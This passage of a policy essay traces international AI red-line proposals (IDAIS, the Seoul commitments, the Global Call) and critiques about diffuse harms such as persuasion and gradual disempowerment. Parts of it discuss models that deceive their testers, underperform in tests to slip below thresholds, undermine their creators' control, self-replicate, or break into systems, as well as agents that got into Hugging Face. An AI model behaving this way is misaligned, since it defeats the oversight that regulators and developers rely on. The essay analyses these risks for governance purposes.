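Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. They held the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Its participants linked red lines to the burden of proof some weeks before Russell did so in his second statement to the Senate.

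CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research center at Berkeley, reproduces their text. If a system crossed a red line, its operator would have to terminate it and every copy immediately. Before release, developers should "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines. For the most advanced models, they should also do this during training. That requirement would have applied to the OpenAI agents that first reached the internet in May 2026.

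The Chinese version is stricter than the English, though neither names any red lines. It uses "must" where the English uses "should", and adds that developers do this to obtain the regulator's approval. It therefore explicitly calls for pre-deployment approval, which English readers had to infer.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced five red lines. Four cover self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks. The fifth bans any system that can regularly mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four.

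If a model can mislead its testers, passing results are weak evidence that it respects the other red lines. A regulator would therefore want to determine first whether the model complies with the red line against deception. This may also be the hardest to determine by testing, because a model that deceives people well enough would pass a test for deception.

In Beijing, IDAIS placed the burden on developers to show "convincingly" that their systems will not cross the red lines. It listed rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of ways to do this, so a developer might meet the standard with thorough tests alone. Russell signed this text too, although he had argued that nobody could show that a large language model complies with even a few red lines.

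The scientists wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and national regulators to adopt common requirements. They also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms. To hold national regulators to the common requirements, they proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly assesses whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023. This kind of pressure works on a country whose companies need foreign customers, but it would do little about a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use or a country with a large enough home market.

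Senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the statement to them, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. This is the organizers' own account, and the officials' enthusiasm did not commit them to anything. The list of signatories was more informative because it included the chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

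The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, produced the most detailed version of the burden of proof. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would make developers prove to their own country's authorities that no system they build or release will cross red lines like those from Beijing. The evidence required would depend on an early-warning threshold, a level of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the threshold, but developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case. The scientists defined a safety case more strictly than many engineers do, as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release.

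This arrangement makes capability thresholds useful in a system of behavioral red lines. Developers would have to pay for a safety case for an agent that can find software flaws, but not for a small translation model. But the arrangement relies on measuring abilities correctly, and a model that underperformed in tests could be wrongly placed below the threshold.

In addition to evidence gathered before release, the Venice participants wanted software that checks, while a model is running, whether the assumptions in its safety case still hold. The software would also shut the model down if someone used it in a setting the case did not cover. This would address some of the changes that occur after testing, such as new tools.

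In Shanghai in July 2025, the group called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on AI safety in China, notes that earlier statements treated the risks as largely in the future. The Shanghai participants said that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. Xudong Pan, the first author of the Fudan University paper on self-replication, signed the statement. In their summary, the organizers ask developers for rigorous evaluations, attacks by testers, and monitoring before and after release, which is less than the Venice demand that developers demonstrate compliance.

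The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, turned to human misuse of AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that, within a year, groups with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities. The participants asked states to cooperate on protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening models' safeguards and improving evaluations. The university's account mentions loss of control only as one of the broader challenges ahead and does not mention red lines. Three months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without any malicious person directing them.

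### What companies promised in Seoul

Between the Beijing and Venice meetings, 16 AI companies made voluntary promises at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, runs the measurements and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. Its own rules therefore require some evidence before a release, but it doesn't have to convince a regulator, and it can revise a threshold that a new model is about to exceed. Most of these thresholds also apply to a model's capabilities rather than its behavior. For example, OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of a model with a critical level of skill at cyberattacks until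 it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not prohibit the model from carrying out an attack.

Some signatories did not keep even these promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called global compliance "patchy" and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. One of them, Zhipu, later signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines under its new name, Z.ai.

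### The Global Call

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the Global Call at a high-level UN meeting in New York on September 22, 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, Russell's center at Berkeley and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, had set it up. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations among the first signatories. They included ten Nobel laureates, a co-founder of OpenAI and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

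By July 2026, more than 300 people and more than 90 organizations had signed. One was Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The heads of state and ministers the campaign counted had all left office, so their signatures could not commit a government.

The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, about 15 months later, and to ensure that the lines were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign justified the deadline by saying that dangers once thought speculative were already appearing. It cited forecasts that Google DeepMind had published in 2024, in which experts thought AI systems might be able to spread across the internet by themselves as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

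The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples of possible lines but endorses none. Four are about the behavior of AI systems: attacking critical infrastructure, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, replicating themselves, and being impossible to shut down once people have lost control. The campaign suggests three levels of enforcement. A treaty would harmonize the rules, national governments would license and audit systems, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would independently check compliance.

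The table compares the texts.

| Text | Behaviors it names | Must developers prove compliance? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | None | Yes, before release and sometimes during training | National regulators |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, weapons help, cyberattacks, deception | Yes | National regulators, subject to an international audit, and multilateral institutions |
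| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | None; each company sets thresholds | No | The companies |
| Venice, September 2024 | Beijing's five, as examples | Yes, with a safety case for the most capable models | National authorities, with an international body to coordinate |
| Shanghai, July 2025 (organizers' summary) | Deception and escape from control, as the main dangers | In part, through required evaluations | Not specified; an international body would coordinate |
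| Global Call, September 2025 | Four, as examples only | Not stated | National governments and an international body, under a treaty |

The burden of proof is clearest in what a few dozen scientists wrote for regulators. It is missing from the promises of the companies that would bear it, and from appeals for which campaigners wanted as many signatures as possible. The Global Call cites the Beijing statement in support of a ban on self-replication but does not repeat that statement's sentence about the onus on developers. Its examples explicitly require evidence before release only for children's products, whose makers would have to assess the effects on children's rights.

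Because of this omission, a government could carry out an agreement to "prohibit self-replication" by fining companies after their AI systems replicate themselves, which is how most of the EU's bans work. The licenses that the campaign wants might put the burden of proof back on developers, since license applicants usually have to supply evidence. But a government can also issue licenses to anyone who fills in a form.

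Russell held to his position at a briefing for the launch, where he said that companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", according to The Verge Today's *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

### Objections to a text without lines

Critics complained that signatories with opposed views could agree only because the text contained no red lines. The list of signatories supports this criticism, since it includes both PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, which develops them. Both can favor red lines in general, but a ban on using AI to speed up AI research would probably suit only one of them.

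The organizers were deliberately vague because they thought scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions together. The ozone treaties offer some support for that approach. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Two years later they added limits in the Montreal Protocol, which the campaign cites as a success. However, the ozone negotiators knew which chemicals were at issue and could measure how much of each a country produced, while governments have no comparable measure of power-seeking.

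Some of the campaign's other precedents are weaker than they look. For example, it cites the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning as successful cooperation, but the declaration is not binding and 34 countries voted against it.

The US government objected to global enforcement. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. This position ruled out the independent institution "with teeth" that Niki Iliadis of The Future Society had called for at the launch. It also conflicted with the Beijing scientists' plan, which relied on multilateral enforcement and an international audit as well as on national regulators. The United States could still have adopted the national part of that plan, but it had not.

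China's government was friendlier to international rules, though it had not accepted this set of them. An action plan from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai supported a UN-centered approach, mutually recognized risk testing, and sharing information about threats. Concordia AI noted that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and that nobody had announced who would carry it out. Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that countries should form a framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The collection also includes a Chinese call to ensure that people can "press the stop button at critical moments", which is close to Russell's termination obligation.

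Such remarks suggest that Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously enough to mention it in public, but they are poor evidence of which agreements China would sign. China also wanted to share AI with poorer countries and to host a new global AI organization in Shanghai, and it could pursue both without accepting limits on its own developers.

### From the launch to December 2026

The campaign held six workshops in the six months after its launch. One was the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025 with 76 participants from 16 countries. The Future Society grouped the participants' proposals into seven areas and cautioned that these did not represent full consensus.

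According to the campaign, six kinds of danger came up "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds, because the campaign convened the workshops and its published examples covered all six. The agreement was also about subjects rather than rules, so experts who agree that cyberattacks belong on the list could still disagree about whether an agent may use a password it finds in a file.

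The organizers had hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but they did not. At a session on international coordination there, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that regulations have no practical effect unless a dedicated agency enforces them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued that developing countries would need early help to build safety into their systems. A treaty that requires national regulators to judge safety cases would face both problems, since even rich countries have few people who can do this work.

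In August 2025, a month before the campaign began, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign wanted the panel to publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. The panel can report on the science, but its mandate requires it to be "non-prescriptive" and excludes military AI. It could therefore explain how well anyone can test for self-replication, but it could not recommend a ban or examine an army's hacking agents.

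The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking was discouraging for the campaign because only governments can make a treaty. The United States took part at working level, through a White House adviser whose remarks emphasized adoption and economic growth.

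On September 21, 2026, almost a year after the Global Call, 22 leaders backed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from its launch. All four are permanent members of the UN Security Council, and American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models.

A group of smaller countries can still make a treaty. The campaign points to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which the largest military powers refused to join. Each member could do its part by destroying its own mines. Countries that develop no leading models have nothing comparable to give up, and their main power is to refuse entry to systems whose developers have not shown compliance. Twenty-two countries together could make noncompliance costly for a company that wants their customers, but they could not stop it from testing a dangerous model in its own country.

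In 2024 the presidents of the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. That is a use prohibition, and neither country can check whether the other observes it. After a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. These arrangements might help in a crisis, but they do not prohibit anything.

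UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still appealing for action on AI, according to reports on November 24. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the international agreement that the Global Call had demanded by the end of the year. The campaign had also described two less ambitious outcomes for 2026: a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement by willing states to open talks on a binding treaty. The call by the 22 leaders comes closest to the second, but it is not binding, even on the countries that support it.

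### How states could check one another

If the United States and China agreed to ban self-replication and unauthorized break-ins by AI systems, with the burden of proof on developers, each would worry that the other's regulator was approving weak evidence or that a secret laboratory was ignoring the rule. Neither country could check by satellite whether an agent in the other's data centers was staying within its permissions.

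The computers used to train AI models are easier to observe than the models' behavior, because training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which together use as much electricity as a town. The Venice scientists suggested that states could eventually verify each other's claims through independent audits, software that logs events, and mechanisms built into the chips.

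Imagine that a country declares a data center with 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them for a training run it has not reported. Inspectors pick 300 chips at random and read their tamper-resistant logs. The chance that they miss every chip involved is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so they have a 95 percent chance of catching the deception. This is the rule of three again, but here it favors the inspectors. A large training run has to occupy many chips at once, whereas a model's one violation may lie among a billion harmless replies.

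With this method, inspectors can sample only the data centers they know about. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a country could run a forbidden agent on equipment too small to notice.

Checking the evidence about a particular model is more delicate, because its parameters are valuable secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, asks scientists from several countries to work out independent checks that expose neither parameters nor trade secrets. One existing tool that could help is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one parameter produces a different string. A developer could let inspectors test a model inside the developer's data center and give them its hash. If the inspectors later calculated the same hash from the model in use, they would know it was the one they had tested,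 without taking a copy.

But a matching hash would not show that the developer had kept the same tools, instructions and filters around the model, or that no second model was running elsewhere. The tests are also sensitive. To find out whether a model helps with biological weapons, inspectors have to ask it good questions about them, and neither government would be eager to show the other its questions. Dong accepts that verification cannot remove politics, since countries will dispute where to place the lines and where the test data come from.

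Two arms-control treaties show how much verification can matter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, countries declare their stockpiles and the factories that made them. International inspectors then count the weapons, seal the stores and watch the destruction. By 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 metric tons. That total excludes any weapons that members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013, gave up a large stockpile and later used sarin again. Even so, the inspectors allowed the United States and Russia to destroy their weapons without having to trust each other.

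The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Global Call cites it as evidence that rivals can cooperate at the height of a cold war. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the leak until 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would fail to catch violators and would expose American companies' secrets.

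The largest data centers, like chemical stockpiles, are big, expensive and possible to count. A trained model is more like a germ culture because it is small, easy to copy and useful for legitimate research. Verification therefore seems most realistic for large training runs and least realistic for what AI agents do afterwards, which is what a behavioral red line restricts.

States can start before they have solved all of this. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that governments almost never begin with a comprehensive regime and recommends incident reporting as an early step. Countries would agree on what counts as a critical incident and report each one within about 72 hours. The suggested definition includes theft of a model's parameters, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, deception that defeats safety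 measures, and serious loss of control.

That definition overlaps heavily with the Beijing scientists' list, so diplomats who negotiated it would largely define the red lines without yet having to ban anything. A duty to report could also help countries that cannot inspect foreign laboratories. India, for example, might never have learned of the break-ins at its firms if the companies responsible had not disclosed them.

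## Whether red lines miss the subtler risks

Countries could agree to report a harmful cyberattack within 72 hours because someone can identify when it happened. Other harms people expect from AI don't happen at a specific time. Chatbots might shift public opinion slightly in each of millions of conversations, or thousands of companies might each hand a few more decisions to software, without any system doing something an inspector could report.

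Critics can argue that red lines are bound to miss these harms. The World Economic Forum article requires that prohibited behavior be both measurable and obviously unacceptable, and such behavior will usually be flagrant, like a break-in. An act that is harmless once and damaging only after a billion repetitions does not look unacceptable to anyone. If much of the damage from AI comes from such acts, the systems responsible could comply with every red line, and adding more would not help.

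*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that, in AI safety generally, a focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents can hide harms that build up through daily use. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, chose to focus on risks that reshape human behavior and trust in institutions, perhaps irreversibly.

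Making red lines precise may be part of the problem. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interviewee discussing limits on AI systems doing AI research said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That trustworthiness is a point in their favor, since a company would find it hard to argue its way around a simple rule.

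### Persuasion across millions of conversations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. In the first two experiments, the models moved opinions by about 13.9 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

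None of this requires crossing a red line. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to a human debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, so a rule against false statements would leave much of AI's persuasive effect in place. A test for messages tailored to the listener might also miss this effect, because *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence on whether tailoring makes AI much more persuasive.

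The record of a conversation also cannot show what the person would have thought without it. Finding that out requires a comparison group. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion on some question by an average of *δ* points, and individual changes have a standard deviation of *σ*. By a common rule of thumb, an experimenter who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift needs about

*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²

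people in each of two groups. If *σ* is 20 (an invented figure), detecting a shift of 13.9 points takes about 33 people per group, but detecting a shift of 0.1 points takes 640,000. An inspector could read thousands of conversations with the second chatbot and find nothing wrong with any of them.

Russell raised this danger himself in 2023. He told the Senate that if hundreds of millions of people used chatbots every day, the public might gradually become more hostile toward China, making nuclear war more likely "for no good reason".

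The experiments do not show that anything like this has happened. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and they paid people to take part. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

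The Global Call suggests banning systems that both persuade better than experts and are used to manipulate large populations, which comes closer to covering this harm. The models in these experiments already meet the first condition, at least in text. The second condition concerns a whole campaign, so an inspector could not establish it from one conversation. The EU's ban on manipulation likewise depends on significant harm.

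### The gradual loss of human influence

Governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on people. A state funded by income tax needs productive citizens, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will follow orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence even if no AI system rebels.

Their argument starts with work. Pay for labor makes up about 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If companies replaced most workers with AI, households would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what households want. A government that taxed AI companies' profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters, as is already true in some states that rely on oil revenue. The government could share out the profits, but people would then depend for their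 income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

Suppose a company replaces its accountants with an AI agent because its competitors have done so. The agent files accurate accounts, uses only the machines it is authorized to use and never copies itself. It passes every test, and so do a million other agents in other companies. Even if someone could define power-seeking, a red line against it would not apply, because people are giving these agents power without the agents seeking it.

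Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence with figures such as AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Because these figures describe a whole society, a developer applying to release one model could not supply them, and a regulator could not fairly hold that developer responsible for them.

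This case is more speculative than the one about persuasion, because it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than a measured loss of influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanisms in this scenario and a similar one. People might also notice the change and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries that held back would lose to those that didn't, and that the winners could use their wealth to influence politics and culture.

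### Biased and careless decisions

Suppose ten employers each rely on a recruiter who wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five, and the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten employers buy the same screening model, which has the same error rate as the recruiters but wrongly rejects the same people at every company. One qualified applicant in five then cannot get a job at any of the ten companies, though no single rejection looks unusual.

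If those applicants mostly belong to one ethnic group, the model is discriminating, and discrimination is on the World Economic Forum article's list. A regulator could discover this by comparing rejection rates across thousands of applicants. So the objection goes too far if it assumes that a red line can only apply to a single act. But discrimination is hard to define. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell complained that people define "fair" in many ways or not at all, and asked for precise definitions, possibly different for each sector.

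Careless decisions can do harm without singling out any group. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had claimed benefits. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

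Robodebt was simple software rather than AI, but an AI system could make the same kind of mistake without crossing any of Russell's lines. Each demand looked like an ordinary bill. To see the error, an inspector would have needed payslips that were not in the system's records.

### Russell's own account of diffuse harms

Russell had written about such harms before he proposed red lines. In June 2023, a month before his first Senate testimony, Critch and Russell (2023) sorted the ways AI could harm a whole society by who would be accountable, in *TASRA*. They first asked whether any single group was mainly responsible for the technology. If so, they asked whether its creators expected a major impact, expected harm, intended harm, and were acting for a state. The answers give six types of risk. The last column of the table is a rough judgment about Russell's proposed lines.

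| Type of risk | Example | Would the red lines catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many companies' trading programs crash a market together | No |
| Bigger impact than expected | A research prototype finds an unplanned use | Only if it crosses a line, for example by copying itself |
| Worse impact than expected | A popular product creates problems that it solves only for its users | Rarely |
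| Willful indifference | A company tolerates misinformation as a side effect of profit | Partly, through the line on defamation |
| Criminal weaponization | A terrorist uses AI to cause harm | Often, through the lines on weapons and break-ins |
| State weaponization | A government uses AI in war | Only if the government applies the law to itself |

The first type has already occurred. In the 2010 "flash crash", trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story in which automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually stop serving people. By the time everyone agrees this is harmful, people depend on those companies too much to shut them down.

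They compare slow harms like this to lead in food. The amount in one meal may be too small to notice, but lead can damage people's mental health as it accumulates. Regulators can test food for lead, so a cumulative harm can have a simple test once scientists know what causes it. For persuasion, regulators might measure the number of claims in a reply, but limiting that number would also make a chatbot less useful to a student revising for an exam. Nobody has suggested a comparable measurement on a single system that would reveal a gradual loss of human influence.

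### Whether passing gives false assurance

Another complaint is that red lines could make the neglected risks worse, because the public and legislators might assume that a system that passes is safe. Other industries show that this can happen. In 1912, the *Titanic* carried more lifeboats than British law required, but they had room for only about half of the people aboard. The law based the number of lifeboats on a ship's tonnage but required no more for ships above 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* was more than four times that size.

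Limited tests can still save many lives. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organization funded by insurers, found that drivers of cars with its top rating in an older frontal crash test were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest rating. That result doesn't show how the cars perform in other kinds of crash, but this limitation would be a poor reason to abolish the test.

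The danger therefore depends on what people conclude from a pass. When a medical device reaches the market through a lighter review, US rules forbid its maker to imply that the government has officially approved it. A red-lines law could similarly forbid developers to advertise compliance as proof of safety. It would be harder to stop legislators from deciding that they had dealt with AI and could move on.

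### Whether developers would neglect everything else

In 2012 the same institute began testing how cars hold up when the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers responded by strengthening their cars. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Several manufacturers had improved the side that the institute tested and paid less attention to the other.

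The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of problem in 1991. Rewarding one task draws effort away from another if the two compete for time and attention, but it can increase effort on both if work on the first makes the second easier. Strengthening the frame on the driver's side does nothing for the passenger, whereas better crash-simulation software would help engineers protect both.

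There is some evidence that a list can narrow attention in AI policy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticizes the EU's code of practice for concentrating on four named risks and sidelining discrimination and invented information. This criticism concerns the code's emphasis and does not show that companies cut their spending on other risks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* counted 90 prohibitions that address a use of AI, 24 that address a capability and only 13 that address an outcome, although rules about outcomes are the most natural way to deal with harms that involve no forbidden step.

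### Whether compliance requires understanding

Russell's simplest reply is that the red lines are necessary but not sufficient. This addresses the objection that he mistook a short list for a complete definition of safety, but not the worry that subtler risks will be neglected. His stronger reply is that developers must do research to comply, and that research would also help with risks the list omits.

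Whether red lines also help with subtler risks depends on how developers comply. Suppose two companies must show that their chatbots will not help anyone make a biological weapon. One adds an output filter that blocks text about dangerous pathogens. The other learns what makes its model help or refuse, and can predict when it will refuse. Only the second has learned something it could use to check whether its model also tries to change people's political opinions.

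Companies will usually choose the cheaper method if the regulator accepts it. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale by adding a classifier, without having to explain why the model had complied with the requests. To guard against this problem, the World Economic Forum article calls for red lines that simple filters cannot satisfy. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends that developers who cannot prove compliance turn to new designs instead of "fragile safeguards".

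However, the most realistic proofs, such as a proof that an agent contacts only approved machines, are not about the model itself, so the developer learns nothing from them about persuasion or bias. A regulator who accepts such proofs keeps more products on the market but loses most of the side effect that Russell wants. Requiring evidence about the model would preserve more of that side effect, but the regulator would then have to refuse most of today's language models.

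A phased law could at first accept external barriers, such as filters, and then require evidence about the model itself before wider release. To get that evidence, a regulator might ask the developer to predict how the model will behave, with its filters off, in situations the developer has not seen. A developer that had only built a good filter would probably make poor predictions.

Even real understanding of AI models would help with some of the neglected harms much more than others. A tool that revealed a model's aims could expose a tendency to push users toward an opinion, or show that a hiring model was relying on an applicant's ethnicity. But it would do little about the gradual loss of human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues think could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended. More predictable systems might speed up the loss, because companies would trust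 them with more decisions.

### Liability, audits and research access

Other laws, such as liability law, could cover some of the risks that red lines miss. Liability works best when a victim can identify an injury and the party that caused it. Victims of Robodebt had letters stating how much the government said they owed, and they won a large class-action settlement. A voter whose opinion has moved by two points has no comparable injury and probably does not know it moved.

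Even when an injury is clear, it may be unclear who is responsible. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine categories of conditions that prevent accountability for AI. For example, responsibility can spread across teams within a company, among the companies that build and use a system, or along a chain of sub-agents.

Approval before release could also weaken liability by accident. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally could not sue under state law over the design of a medical device that had passed the government's strictest review. A red-lines law would need to state that approval does not protect a developer from lawsuits, especially over harms the regulator never examined.

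Auditors are better placed than courts to find bias because they can compare thousands of decisions, but only if companies submit to audits. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Researchers who checked 391 employers found published audits from only 18, partly because employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools.

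Research access is probably the most useful remedy for persuasion. In the same testimony that proposed red lines, Russell asked for mandatory access to systems that interact with large numbers of people, because social media companies' secrecy had prevented large experiments on how their products affect users. If the standard deviation is again 20 points, a study with as many conversations as Hackenburg and colleagues' could reliably detect a shift of about 0.8 points, but not one of 0.1. Only a company with millions of users has enough conversations to detect the smaller shift. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* also calls for studies that follow people over time, without assuming that repeated use of AI harms them.

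None of these tools would do much about a general decline in human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important industries. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would try harder to get around the rules as handing decisions to AI became more profitable. A country that accepted the costs alone might also fall behind others.
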